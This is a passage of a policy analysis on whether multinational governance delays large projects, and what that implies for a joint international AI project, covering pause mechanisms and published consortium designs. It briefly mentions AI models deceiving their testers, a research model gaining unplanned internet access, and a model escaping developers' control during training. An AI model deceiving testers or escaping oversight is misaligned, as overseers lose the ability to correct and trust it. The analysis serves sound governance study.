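The best direct estimate of how much delay partners cause comes from the same National Audit Office study. The auditors took a census of 36 programmes in which Britain was buying equipment jointly with other countries. The programmes had slipped by an average of 28 months, and the census attributed about 11 of those months, or 39 percent, to cooperation. The biggest causes were weak joint companies and partners that were slow to approve or fund the next phase.

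The delay from cooperation was concentrated in a third of the programmes. Of the 36 programmes, 23 expected to enter service late, and cooperation was a reported cause in only 12 of those. An average of eleven months across all 36 programmes adds up to 396 months, so the delay from cooperation averaged about 33 months in the 12 affected programmes. A government joining such a programme would have had about a one-in-three chance of a delay from cooperation, averaging nearly three years.

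The 11 months could be too high an estimate of the effect of sharing. A national programme also has to wait for budgets and approvals, but nobody would record that wait as a delay caused by cooperation. Project managers may also blame a foreign ministry more readily than their own. On the other hand, the figure leaves out any delay that planners expected and put in the schedule. It is also based on people's judgement of causes, without a comparison to national programmes.

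Research that compares projects finds less evidence that multinational governance causes delays. *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations* (Hartley and Braddon, 2014) found no evidence that aerospace and defence programmes take longer to develop when more countries take part. A comparison of Boeing with Airbus, which several European countries created together, led to a similar conclusion. Hartley and Braddon admit that poor data made their hypothesis hard to test.

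Large British defence projects from 1999 to 2013 give a similar result. Projects that Britain ran alone entered service 22 months late on average, and collaborative projects 17 months late. But the collaborative group includes equipment that Britain bought ready-made, such as American transport aircraft, which usually arrived on schedule. Without these purchases, the collaborative average would be higher, so the five-month difference is not evidence that joint development is faster. Technical problems were the main cause of delay in both groups.

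Civil engineering projects are more numerous than large science projects and less technically novel. The best-known sample, by Flyvbjerg and his colleagues, covers 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion. They found that cost overruns and delays were common in every region and period and for every kind of transport, and that overruns depended on a project's size, construction time and type of ownership. Delays are evidently normal even for large projects that a single government controls.

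Tunnels are especially useful because some cross borders. *Factors of Schedule and Cost Performance of Tunnel Construction Megaprojects* (De Marco and Narbaev, 2021) covers 39 large road and rail tunnels, 23 percent of them transnational. Among the 26 with usable schedule data, the average delay was 34 percent of the planned duration. Public projects averaged 33 percent and privately financed ones 35 percent, which was not a significant difference. Whether a tunnel crossed a border made no significant difference either. De Marco and Narbaev concluded that involving several governments is unlikely to predict poor performance.

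That conclusion is stronger than their data allow. Only 13 of the 39 tunnels were complete, so some of the delays could still grow. The main sponsor of the research was the company building the tunnel between France and Italy, which would presumably welcome the finding that projects run by two governments do no worse than those run by one. The researchers also acknowledge that their sample was small, so a real difference might not have been statistically significant.

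The tunnels are a useful comparison for complaints about slow international negotiations. Most were national projects, yet they took almost eight years on average to get from public announcement to formal approval. ITER's 18-month deadlock over a site looks less unusual beside that figure, although a national project could not have had that dispute between countries.

### What a handful of projects can show

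The tunnel data also make it possible to calculate how many projects a good comparison would need. The delays had a standard deviation, a measure of how widely they were spread, of 29 percentage points. Suppose someone compares four multinational projects with four national ones that have the same spread. The difference between the two averages will vary by luck, and its typical variation, the standard error, is

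29 × √(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 20.5 percentage points

Researchers usually treat a difference as significant only if it is at least about twice its standard error. Here that threshold is 41 points, or more than four years on a ten-year plan. If sharing a project really added one year (10 points), which is close to the British auditors' 11 months, this comparison would have little chance of detecting it.

To bring twice the standard error down to 10 points, the comparison would need about 67 projects in each group:

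2 × 29 × √(1/67 + 1/67) ≈ 10 percentage points

Even then, the study would miss a true effect of 10 points about half the time, because chance would put the measured difference below the threshold as often as above it. If about six of the 26 tunnels with schedule data crossed borders, the same share as in the whole sample, only a difference of about 27 points or more would have been significant. The tunnel study is therefore compatible with either no effect or an effect that adds two years to a ten-year schedule.

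The problem is worse in big science, because delays vary more. The delays of JET, Wendelstein 7-X and ITER were 0, 80 and 180 percent, a standard deviation of about 90 percentage points. With that much variation, a study would need about 650 projects in each group, far more than exist. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that large science projects were too few and too different from one another to compare directly, even within a national budget.

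A few extreme cases can also dominate an average. Of the 53 major NASA projects GAO examined that had completed development since 2009, three accounted for almost half of the total cost overruns. NASA's missions would otherwise be useful for measuring how foreign partners affect delays, since some have them and others don't. But if delays were as concentrated as overruns, the result would depend heavily on whether those three projects happened to have partners.

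### A range for the effect

The evidence suggests that multinational governance accounts for somewhere between zero and 40 percent of the slippage after a project's approval. JET, the tunnels and the comparisons of aircraft programmes are all compatible with zero. The upper figure comes from the British census and from the crude comparison of ITER with Wendelstein 7-X. These two sources agree partly by luck, since the first rests on managers' opinions and the second on a single German machine.

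A project could fall outside this range. A single partner that cannot pay may cause more delay, as Russia did on the early Space Station. Russia accounted for between about a quarter and two-thirds of the worst-case delay in the 1998 risk analysis. Sharing a project between countries could also make it faster if that kept a government from cutting the budget. The range also excludes time spent on negotiations before the first baseline.

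The share of delay due to multinational governance probably depends more on a project's rules than on its number of members. A project with JET's common budget and single management would be near the bottom of the range, and one with ITER's original rules would be near the top. If an approved project finished five years late, multinational governance would account for between zero and about two years of the delay.

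## Whether construction delays predict the pace of AI training

The estimate of zero to 40 percent comes mostly from machines, weapons and tunnels, which take years to build and which nobody can try out early. Developers of frontier AI instead train one model after another. Training adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model behaves, and it requires thousands of chips in a data centre. A joint AI project would therefore involve some construction, which could be late for the usual reasons, but a lot of its work would have little in common with building ITER.

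### One machine or a series of models

| | Building one machine | Training successive models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a cycle | Almost 14 years for the Large Hadron Collider, 28 for ITER | Months |
| Cost of a failed attempt | 14 months and over $50 million for CERN's 2008 accident | Hours for a broken chip, up to months for a spoiled run |
| Work possible before everything arrives | Little, because ITER's ring cannot close without its last sector | A lot, because small experiments need few chips |
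| Dependence on unique parts | High | Low for any single chip, high for the firms that make them |
| Ease of copying | A second machine costs almost as much as the first | Anyone with the weights can copy them as a file |

The language model BLOOM is a useful early case because a multinational group trained it. The BigScience collaboration, organised by the AI company Hugging Face, brought together more than a thousand researchers from over 60 countries. They began work in May 2021 and trained the model on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, from 11 March to 6 July 2022, finishing a day later than expected.

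They could forecast the date so well because the length of a training run is mostly arithmetic. BLOOM has 176 billion weights and learned from 366 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With the memory-saving method that BigScience used, each weight needs about eight operations per token. The 384 chips each managed about 150 trillion operations a second, so

operations needed = 8 × 176 billion × 366 billion ≈ 5.2 × 10²³

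operations per second = 384 × 150 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁶

training time ≈ 9 million seconds, or about 104 days

The run took 117 days, including interruptions. ITER's managers have no comparable formula for estimating how long it will take to weld nine sectors into a ring.

Chip failures also set training back little. Stas Bekman, an engineer on the project, wrote in *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* (2022) that one or two chips failed each week. The team saved a copy of the partly trained model every three hours, so each failure lost an hour and a half of training on average. The researchers had earlier tried to train a model with 104 billion weights on older chips, but its calculations became unstable beyond recovery. They suspected the format in which the chips stored numbers, so they chose one with a wider range for BLOOM and avoided the problem.

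BLOOM is weaker evidence about a project run by governments. France already owned the supercomputer, the researchers had no secrets to protect, and no council of member states had to approve the run. BLOOM was also well behind the frontier, since OpenAI had described GPT-3, a model of almost the same size, in May 2020. BigScience shows that people from many countries can train a model on time when one country supplies the computer and doesn't interfere with their work.

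The arithmetic also predicts only when training will end, not how good the model will be. Even if a run finishes on time, developers may find that the model is unreliable or deceptive, in which case they have to redo some of the work.

### Data centres, power and chips

A joint AI project would need buildings, electricity, cooling, a secure site and a supply of advanced chips before it could train a large model. These parts of the project most resemble ITER or the Space Station. Work on algorithms, experiments and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples) resembles those projects much less, because researchers can do it on whatever computers they have.

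Europe has some experience of sharing computing hardware. The European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which has deployed 12 of them, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The largest is JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany. EuroHPC chose the site in June 2022 and originally planned to install the machine from 2023. But the partners didn't sign the main contract until October 2023, and JUPITER officially opened in September 2025, about two years late. That delay is much shorter than ITER's, but the project was still slow by industry standards. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 chips in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days, by its own account, while JUPITER has about 24,000.

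The next step is a set of "AI gigafactories", data centres large enough to train frontier models. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that the plan dates from February 2025 and that an informal call drew 77 proposals. The European Commission proposed the necessary legal changes on 15 July 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025). Awesome Capital's *EU to open call for AI gigafactories in early 2026* (2025) reports that in December 2025 a Commission vice-president promised a formal call in early 2026. The call opened on 30 July 2026, with bids due on 12 November.

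The deadline then moved twice. On 22 October Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived and that the Commission had extended the deadline to 3 December. The lack of bids doesn't necessarily show low interest, because bidders for large contracts often wait until the last few days. On 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline for one of the call's two lots again, to 4 February 2027. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), member states needed time to finish their national budget procedures and commit money.

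The second extension, which lasts nine weeks, is one of the few delays in this field that can be traced directly to shared funding. A single government would have had to wait for only one budget procedure.

Other delays stem more from a shortage of money. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites a Commission estimate of at least €4–5 billion for each site. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU had committed only about €1 billion when the call opened. Most of the public funding will come from the EU budget that starts in 2028, and EuroHPC expects private investors to add more than €20 billion.

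EuroHPC planned to choose up to seven sites in early 2027 and have them working within 18 months. Even if the extensions do not delay that choice, the first gigafactory might not open until the second half of 2028, more than three years after the announcement. Companies would own and run the sites, and the public partners would buy computing time from them, so the scheme is closer to a group of governments renting computers together than to ITER. Even so, it has lost months before construction has started.

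In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Max Reddel and Bálint Pataki of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels called late infrastructure a chronic problem in the EU. They wanted the project to hire people who had built AI clusters in industry. They thought Europe would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, at no more than five linked sites, to compete with the leading companies by 2026.

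The supply of chips is the most worrying part because, as Stan notes, the gigafactories will still depend on American chips. A joint project without the United States would need the US government's permission to buy them. If the United States joined, the project would still depend on that one member for its chips.

### Software overruns and modular projects

Projects with few physical parts also run late. McKinsey and the University of Oxford studied more than 5,400 IT projects in *Delivering Large-Scale IT Projects on Time, on Budget, and on Value* (2012) and found that large software projects took 33 percent longer than planned on average and cost 66 percent more. Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier studied 1,471 IT projects in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011). The average project cost 27 percent more than planned, but one in six cost about three times its budget and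 took almost 70 percent longer than planned.

Software projects shared by governments can do even worse. European police and border guards use the second Schengen Information System to share alerts about missing people and stolen property. According to a 2014 review by the European Court of Auditors, the European Commission took on the system's development in December 2001 and was to finish within five years. The system started only in April 2013, more than six years late, and cost about eight times the first estimate. The auditors found that politics rather than technical analysis had determined the original deadline. Requirements also kept changing, and some member states lost confidence and pressed for an alternative.

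The system's delays count against the view that only hardware makes multinational projects slow. But the system resembled ITER in that one unprepared country could hold up the rest. Each country had to connect its own national database, and the partners planned to switch over together. Training a language model doesn't require this, so if one member's researchers are not ready, the others can train without them, provided the rules allow it.

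In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner argue that modular projects, which repeat a small unit many times, stay closest to their plans. In their data, solar power projects cost 1 percent more than planned on average and wind farms 13 percent more, compared with 73 percent for IT and 120 percent for nuclear power. A solar farm's builder installs the same panel thousands of times, gets better at it, and can sell electricity before installing the last one. ITER's crews likewise learned from one sector module to the next. Solar farms are also simple and use proven technology, so modularity may not fully explain their low overruns.

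A data centre is modular in this sense because it consists of rows of nearly identical machines. JUPITER occupies about 50 prefabricated container modules, which its planners chose partly to save construction time. It was still late, because modular construction does not shorten the tender process. Successive AI models are less modular. Each one reuses code, data and staff from the last, but developers usually make it larger or train it differently, so experience helps them less than it helps someone installing another panel.

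### What a year's delay costs

The usual measure of AI progress is the time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR. METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR would expect the model to succeed half the time. The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and the model usually works several times faster than the person.

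In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time of this horizon at about 3.6 months. A year therefore contains

12 / 3.6 ≈ 3.3 doublings

and 2 to the power of 3.3 is about 10. If a joint project finished a model a year late and its rivals kept to the trend, their models would by then handle tasks about ten times as long. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. Ten times that is 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

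The answer depends a good deal on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier update, put it at 89 days based on the trend since 2024 and 131 days based on the trend since 2023.

| Length of the slip | Rivals' gain, doubling every 89 days | Every 3.6 months | Every 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 times | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 4.1 times | 3.2 times | 2.6 times |
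| 1 year | 17 times | 10 times | 7 times |

By the middle column, rivals' horizons would grow about 1.5 times in the nine weeks that EuroHPC allowed for national budgets. If a joint project's data centre opened a year late and multinational governance caused up to 40 percent of the delay, as estimated, governance would account for at most about five months, during which rivals' horizons would grow about 2.5 times. The rest of the tenfold gap would come from causes that a national project might share.

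Rivals' models would not necessarily be ten times as useful, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most real work. The models did less well on the new tests that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful.

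In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to check the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. He calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, they are 33 times as long as OpenAI's models achieve on real internal work and 41 times as long as Google's achieve. A constant ratio would not change how far a year's delay would put a project behind its rivals, because real horizons would still grow tenfold in that year. But Naam also finds that the ratio is growing. If he is right, rivals would gain less than tenfold on commercially important work, though a year would still be a long time to fall behind.

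The table may also understate how far a delay sets a project back. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. If the estimate is right, a leading company has better AI research assistants than a project that is behind, so one delay makes another more likely.

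A late AI project can catch up by copying, whereas ITER, a late reactor, had nobody to copy. The AI project can adopt published methods, start from a model with public weights, or order the newest chips if its data centre is not finished.

### How quickly OpenAI stopped and restarted

In 2026 OpenAI stopped parts of its work several times for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first case, which involved a model trained to work on long tasks. Employees using it internally saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design new tests.

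In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that engineers used the time to strengthen training environments and extend monitoring. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and tested its safeguards on smaller runs in the meantime. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that many other jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

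A second, broader pause followed a month later, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October. During that pause, OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

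OpenAI has also shortened the time it takes to stop a run. Under the rules it announced in August, staff must pause a run unless they establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). By November, a central system could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

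These interruptions lasted 11 days and two weeks. ITER's dispute over its foundations lasted eight months, and CERN needed 14 months to restore its beams. The difference has mostly physical causes. OpenAI could save a half-trained model and load it again later, and its engineers could use idle chips for other experiments. A builder who stops has to store parts, keep specialist crews on the payroll and perhaps renegotiate contracts.

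This account warrants some caution because much of it comes from OpenAI, which would like people to believe that it can stop when it has to. OpenAI is also a single company, whose managers can quickly order a pause and end it when they are satisfied. The episodes are therefore good evidence that the technology allows short pauses, but they provide hardly any evidence about how long several governments would take to agree to end one.

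### Delays in every cycle

Short cycles make it easier to recover from setbacks in AI training, but they could also make training unusually sensitive to slow approvals. ITER's members approve a new baseline every several years. A joint AI project might need approval each time it started a large run, moved to the next stage of training or let more people use a model.

Companies are already adding such steps. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Inside a company, one group of managers can read the documents and decide whether to continue. In a joint project, each member might want its own experts to read them, and some members might have to consult a ministry in their own government.

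Suppose a training cycle takes 18 weeks, and the members add three reviews of three weeks each. The cycle then takes 27 weeks, so the project works at two-thirds of its former pace. A data centre that opens a year late delays the project by a year once, whereas the reviews add another four months of delay every year.

Secrecy could have a similar effect. Because anyone who steals the weights has the model, members would want strict controls on who could enter the site, see the code or carry anything out. New staff might wait months for security clearance, and a member might refuse to accept another member's vetting. Researchers on an isolated network might also be unable to use the best commercial AI models, which would be a serious handicap if METR is right about how much those models speed up research. Reddel and Pataki suggest strict rules for the most sensitive research and an open tier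 for work with companies. That would help researchers on the open tier, but the frontier models would presumably be on the strict one.

Members might also insist on shared control of the weights, so that no government could take the model and leave. They could encrypt the weights and split the key among themselves. If every experiment required all the members' parts of the key, work would be interrupted every day, and research could go only as fast as the slowest member replied. Requiring them only to move the weights off the site or release the model would also protect against theft by a member, but would interrupt work perhaps a few times a year.

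JET and CERN avoided most delays of this kind by leaving routine decisions to their managers. A joint AI project could do the same, but it would be harder because governments care more about who controls a powerful AI model than about who approves a magnet. The delays would also be easy to overlook. If the baseline schedule included nine weeks of reviews in every cycle, the project could meet all its dates, report a schedule performance index of 1.0, and still fall a further year behind its rivals over three years.

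## What published designs for a joint AI project assume about speed

Almost everyone who has designed a joint AI project wants to keep committees from slowing it down. Some want the project to be so far ahead that it can stop without losing its lead when its models become dangerous, while others want it to catch up with American companies.

Four designs are detailed enough to compare. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote one for Forethought, with a draft treaty, and modelled it on Intelsat, the consortium through which governments shared communications satellites. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single developer for the whole world. *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, by Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, describes a coalition that starts small and grows. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues,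 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, sets out a European institution.

| Design | Members | Voting rule | Contributions | Sites | Intended pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany; others can buy in | Votes by investment, 52 percent for the US; simple majority, or two-thirds for major decisions | Money, services or products | Data centres across the founding members, with half the computing power in the US | Get far ahead, then slow down at crucial points |
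| MAGIC | Any country that signs | None specified | Collective support from members | One, or fewer than ten linked labs | Expand slowly, and only after proving safety |
| Brundage | A few companies and countries at first, eventually all countries | Undecided, with wider approval for bigger decisions | Growing shares of computing power, plus staff and know-how | One or more secure data centres | Security and safety first, then acceleration |
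| Centre for Future Generations | EU and associated European countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Votes partly by investment; supermajority for major decisions | Mostly money, paid up front | A secure central hub and several computing hubs | Start quickly and work like a start-up |

### Getting ahead in order to stop

MacAskill wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt. He concedes this would speed up AI development. He would gladly accept AGI arriving earlier if its developers could stop and start as they chose, which he thinks would require a decisive lead.

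On METR's trend, a project could pause for six months and still be level with its rivals afterwards only if it started with a time horizon more than three times as long as theirs. MacAskill proposes reducing the necessary lead by restricting the rivals. Members would need the project's permission for any training run of their own above 10²⁷ operations, about 1,900 times as many as BLOOM's training required. Non-member countries would have to accept the same limit or lose all AI-related trade.

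Brundage also wants a lead that leaves time for safety, but proposes a different order of steps. The partners would first develop secure chips and data centres, so that nobody could steal their models. They would then work together on safety research and agree on how much risk to accept before combining their computing power to train much more capable models. He expects progress to accelerate once they combine it, since each company now has well under half of the relevant chips and knows some tricks that the others don't.

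If the partners could not make a model meet their agreed safety standard, they would slow down and use their chips for beneficial applications in the meantime. Brundage admits that the number and competence of developers outside the project would limit how long they could do this.

In Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal, MAGIC would not need a lead over competitors, because it would be the only organisation allowed to train advanced models. Its researchers would first try to build systems about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, using designs whose safety they could prove. They would move slowly to more capable models if they succeeded, and stop building and wait for a breakthrough if they failed. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that concentrating research in one place could be inefficient, and that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on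 safety.

The weak point of this plan is the ban on everyone else, which member countries would enforce by limiting the computing power of outside training runs. If a new algorithm halved the computing power needed for a dangerous model, the limit would have to fall by half, and every member would have to enforce the stricter limit, probably against its own companies.

The slowness in all three designs is deliberate. Brundage comes closest to welcoming slowness from shared governance, calling some risk aversion and search for consensus "desirable and part of the point". But he also fears that too much of it would make the project useless, and he lists bureaucracy among the serious objections to his own plan.

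A project run by a single country can also include deliberate pauses. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes them for a project run by the US government alone. Leaders or technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. Developers would have to argue that each new stage was safe before starting it, and a board of technical experts would have the legal power to refuse permission. Leaders could also give up on building AGI quickly.

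Under her design, the designers could set the amount of checking directly, without relying on disagreements between governments to slow the project down. Staff would report on a model's abilities at regular intervals, whenever it showed certain dangerous abilities, and each time they had increased its effective computing power by a set factor. (Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips.) When she wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for tests at every doubling and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, OpenAI's rule would require six rounds of tests and Google DeepMind's two.

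### Catching up

The Centre for Future Generations worries instead that Europe will depend on AI it neither builds nor controls. Petropoulos and colleagues want an institution as efficient as a technology start-up but still accountable to the public. It would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. They do not expect it to lead the world at once, but they want it to be able to one day.

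These designs reject a treaty organisation like CERN because governments usually take years to set one up. They prefer a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body. EuroHPC, which is a Joint Undertaking, began work ten months after the Commission proposed it. That is quick for a new institution, but it is weak evidence of how soon the institution would have its computers, since EuroHPC's JUPITER supercomputer opened about two years late.

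The European plan also reserves at least a quarter of spending on computing and staff for fundamental work on making AI understandable and reliable. This would give safety research some protection from cuts if costs overran. The institution would also decide in advance which new AI abilities should trigger extra checks, even if those checks made it less efficient. So under the plan, the institution would start fast but might have to slow down as its models became more dangerous.

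European governments are in a hurry too. On 30 November 2026 an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). If METR's trend holds, the leading models' time horizons will grow about 32-fold in 18 months, so Europe would be trying to catch up with models that are improving quickly.

Two days later seven countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, lists the countries as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. They plan a non-profit laboratory that combines public computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire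 EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected opening in the second quarter of 2027. One purpose is to make Europe less reliant on American and Chinese suppliers.

Opening within about seven months would be very fast for a laboratory shared by seven governments. It is possible partly because the countries are contributing computing time, which they can supply without first building a new data centre. But the private money is only €160 million a year, and the Centre for Future Generations thought such an institution needed more than €10 billion a year. The public computing time will narrow that gap, but probably not by much.

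At the end of a conference in Paris that week, French President Emmanuel Macron said that Europeans had "no other choice" but to accelerate and that they could win the race, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

### Votes, jobs and contributions

None of the four designs requires unanimity, though MacAskill's could come close to it in practice. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. The other eight founders would together hold 15 percent, 10 percent would be reserved for all countries that follow the rules, and later members could buy the remaining 23 percent. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

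What this means depends on how the members count shares that nobody has bought yet:

if all shares count: 52 + 15 = 67 percent, just over two-thirds

if only the founders' shares count: 52 / 67 ≈ 78 percent for the United States alone

Under the stricter count, the founders could make a major decision by themselves only if all nine agreed, at least until other countries joined and voted with them. Under the looser count, the United States would have enough votes on its own, and only the requirement that six of the nine founders agree would restrain it. MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out that requirement. He presents the details as a first attempt and expects many of them to be wrong, but a small ambiguity like this could determine whether the project has to wait for one government to decide or for nine.

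He also wants every founder's leaders to have access to switches that shut down the data centres, in case the United States tries to seize the centres. If one government could use the switches alone, it could stop all the work over a dispute about money or jobs, which would be a stronger veto than any ITER member has.

In the European plan, a board of national representatives would vote on strategy and an executive director would handle everything else. The director could not add a new layer of management without the board's permission, a rule that might have prevented some of the excess management at ITER. The MAGIC proposal leaves the voting rule open, so its members would have to negotiate one before they could start, possibly among more countries than ITER had.

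Brundage warns that a country or company with a secret AI programme could join the joint project, vote to slow it down, and use the time to catch up. This danger hardly applied to the earlier projects. He suggests choosing some decision-makers by lottery, so that they have no interest in such a delay. Governments consider AI vital to their security, so they would probably be reluctant to let people chosen at random make decisions about it.

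The designs differ more on hiring. Petropoulos and colleagues warn against nationality requirements, which EuroHPC adopted voluntarily. EuroHPC had only 36 staff after recruiting in 2023, although it blamed a lack of administrators and the difficulty of finding specialists. MacAskill's design avoids the problem by hiring one or more existing AI companies to do the development. MAGIC would select researchers for expertise and, where possible, international representation. A similar aim at ITER led members to claim particular posts.

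The European plan is closest to CERN's rule on contributions, since most of the money would come up front. MacAskill would let members supply services or products, which could recreate ITER's dependence on particular suppliers, though he would pay companies to do the central work. In Brundage's plan, one company might commit 1 percent of its computing power, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3 percent. One late contribution would not stop the rest, but no partner would raise its share until the others had matched its current one, so the least willing partner could hold back the whole project's growth.

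Each design trades some legitimacy or influence for speed. MacAskill acknowledges that his founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible one. The European plan leaves out both the United States and China, so it could not slow down the leading companies even if it worked perfectly. MAGIC would be open to every country, which makes it the most legitimate of the four, but its proposal does not address whether governments could be persuaded to accept it.

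### Inspecting instead of building

Some people who worry about AI risk think a "CERN for AI" is a distraction. In their view, the politically realistic version is a new public laboratory that trails the leading companies and does little for safety, and the version that would help most, a general pause followed by a merger of the leading developers, is very unlikely. They argue that governments lack enforcement and political will more than they lack research, so governments should agree on limits for all developers and then create an inspection agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to check compliance.

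This objection is strong against a European laboratory, which has no power over anyone else's training runs. It is weaker against MacAskill's design and MAGIC, because both need inspectors to enforce their limits on outsiders, so an inspection agency could be the first step towards either. The objection also depends on a shortage of research not being the main problem. If nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model safe, inspectors can stop developers from building one but cannot tell them how to build it safely.

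In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Countries can agree on a call for testing much more easily than on a shared laboratory, which would require them to decide who pays, who hosts it and who controls the models.

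Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, supports a joint project but is doubtful about international cooperation. The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces Robert Wright's account of an interview at Davos that January. When asked, Hassabis said he thought he would favour a pause if every other leading company agreed to one. He also described his old hope that the best scientists would take the final steps to AGI together in an international equivalent of CERN. But he thought a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use" unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards, and he called international cooperation "a little bit tricky at the moment".

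Wright remarked that this promise was easy to make because nobody expected the other companies to agree. Hassabis's condition is still a problem for MacAskill's and Brundage's designs, which both start with a small group of countries. Those countries would have to get far enough ahead, or offer outsiders a good enough deal, before the remaining developers made a pause pointless.

### The friction that a fast design removes

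People who hope a joint project will be slow usually count on its members to object. In MacAskill's design, their objections would have most effect after training. His list of major decisions includes releasing a model but not starting a larger training run. The United States could start one against the wishes of every other member, provided it complied with a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a model can be dangerous before release, for instance if it escapes its developers' control during training or is stolen while staff are using it internally.

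The members could deal with this by voting before every large run. Suppose each of nine governments has an 80 percent chance of approving a run, independently of the others. The run would go ahead 91 percent of the time if six approvals were enough, but only 13 percent of the time (0.8 to the ninth power) if the vote had to be unanimous. Requiring unanimity would slow the project down, but a government could block a run because it wanted a data centre just as easily as because it had evidence that the last model had deceived its testers.

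A project with constant friction would also soon lose the lead that was supposed to let it pause. MacAskill and Brundage rely on quick decisions most of the time so that the project can take longer over a decision when it matters. A slow project could keep its lead only if nobody else were allowed to train large models, as under MAGIC, which would require governments to agree on a worldwide ban first.

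## When slowness would give alignment research more time

A delay in a joint AI project helps alignment researchers only if they have capable models to study in the meantime and the project doesn't cut their staff or computing power to pay for the delay. It also doesn't help if someone outside the project reaches the same capability first, because the dangerous model then exists whether or not the project is ready for it.

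### Counting usable months

A simple formula combines these conditions. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured its inputs:

usable months = slip × share of the slip with capable models available × alignment staffing relative to normal, up to the lead over outsiders

Staffing here includes computing power, and a usable month is a month of alignment work at the normal rate. Suppose a project slips by 12 months, its researchers have a capable model for half of that time, and the alignment team is at 70 percent of its normal strength:

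12 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 4.2 months

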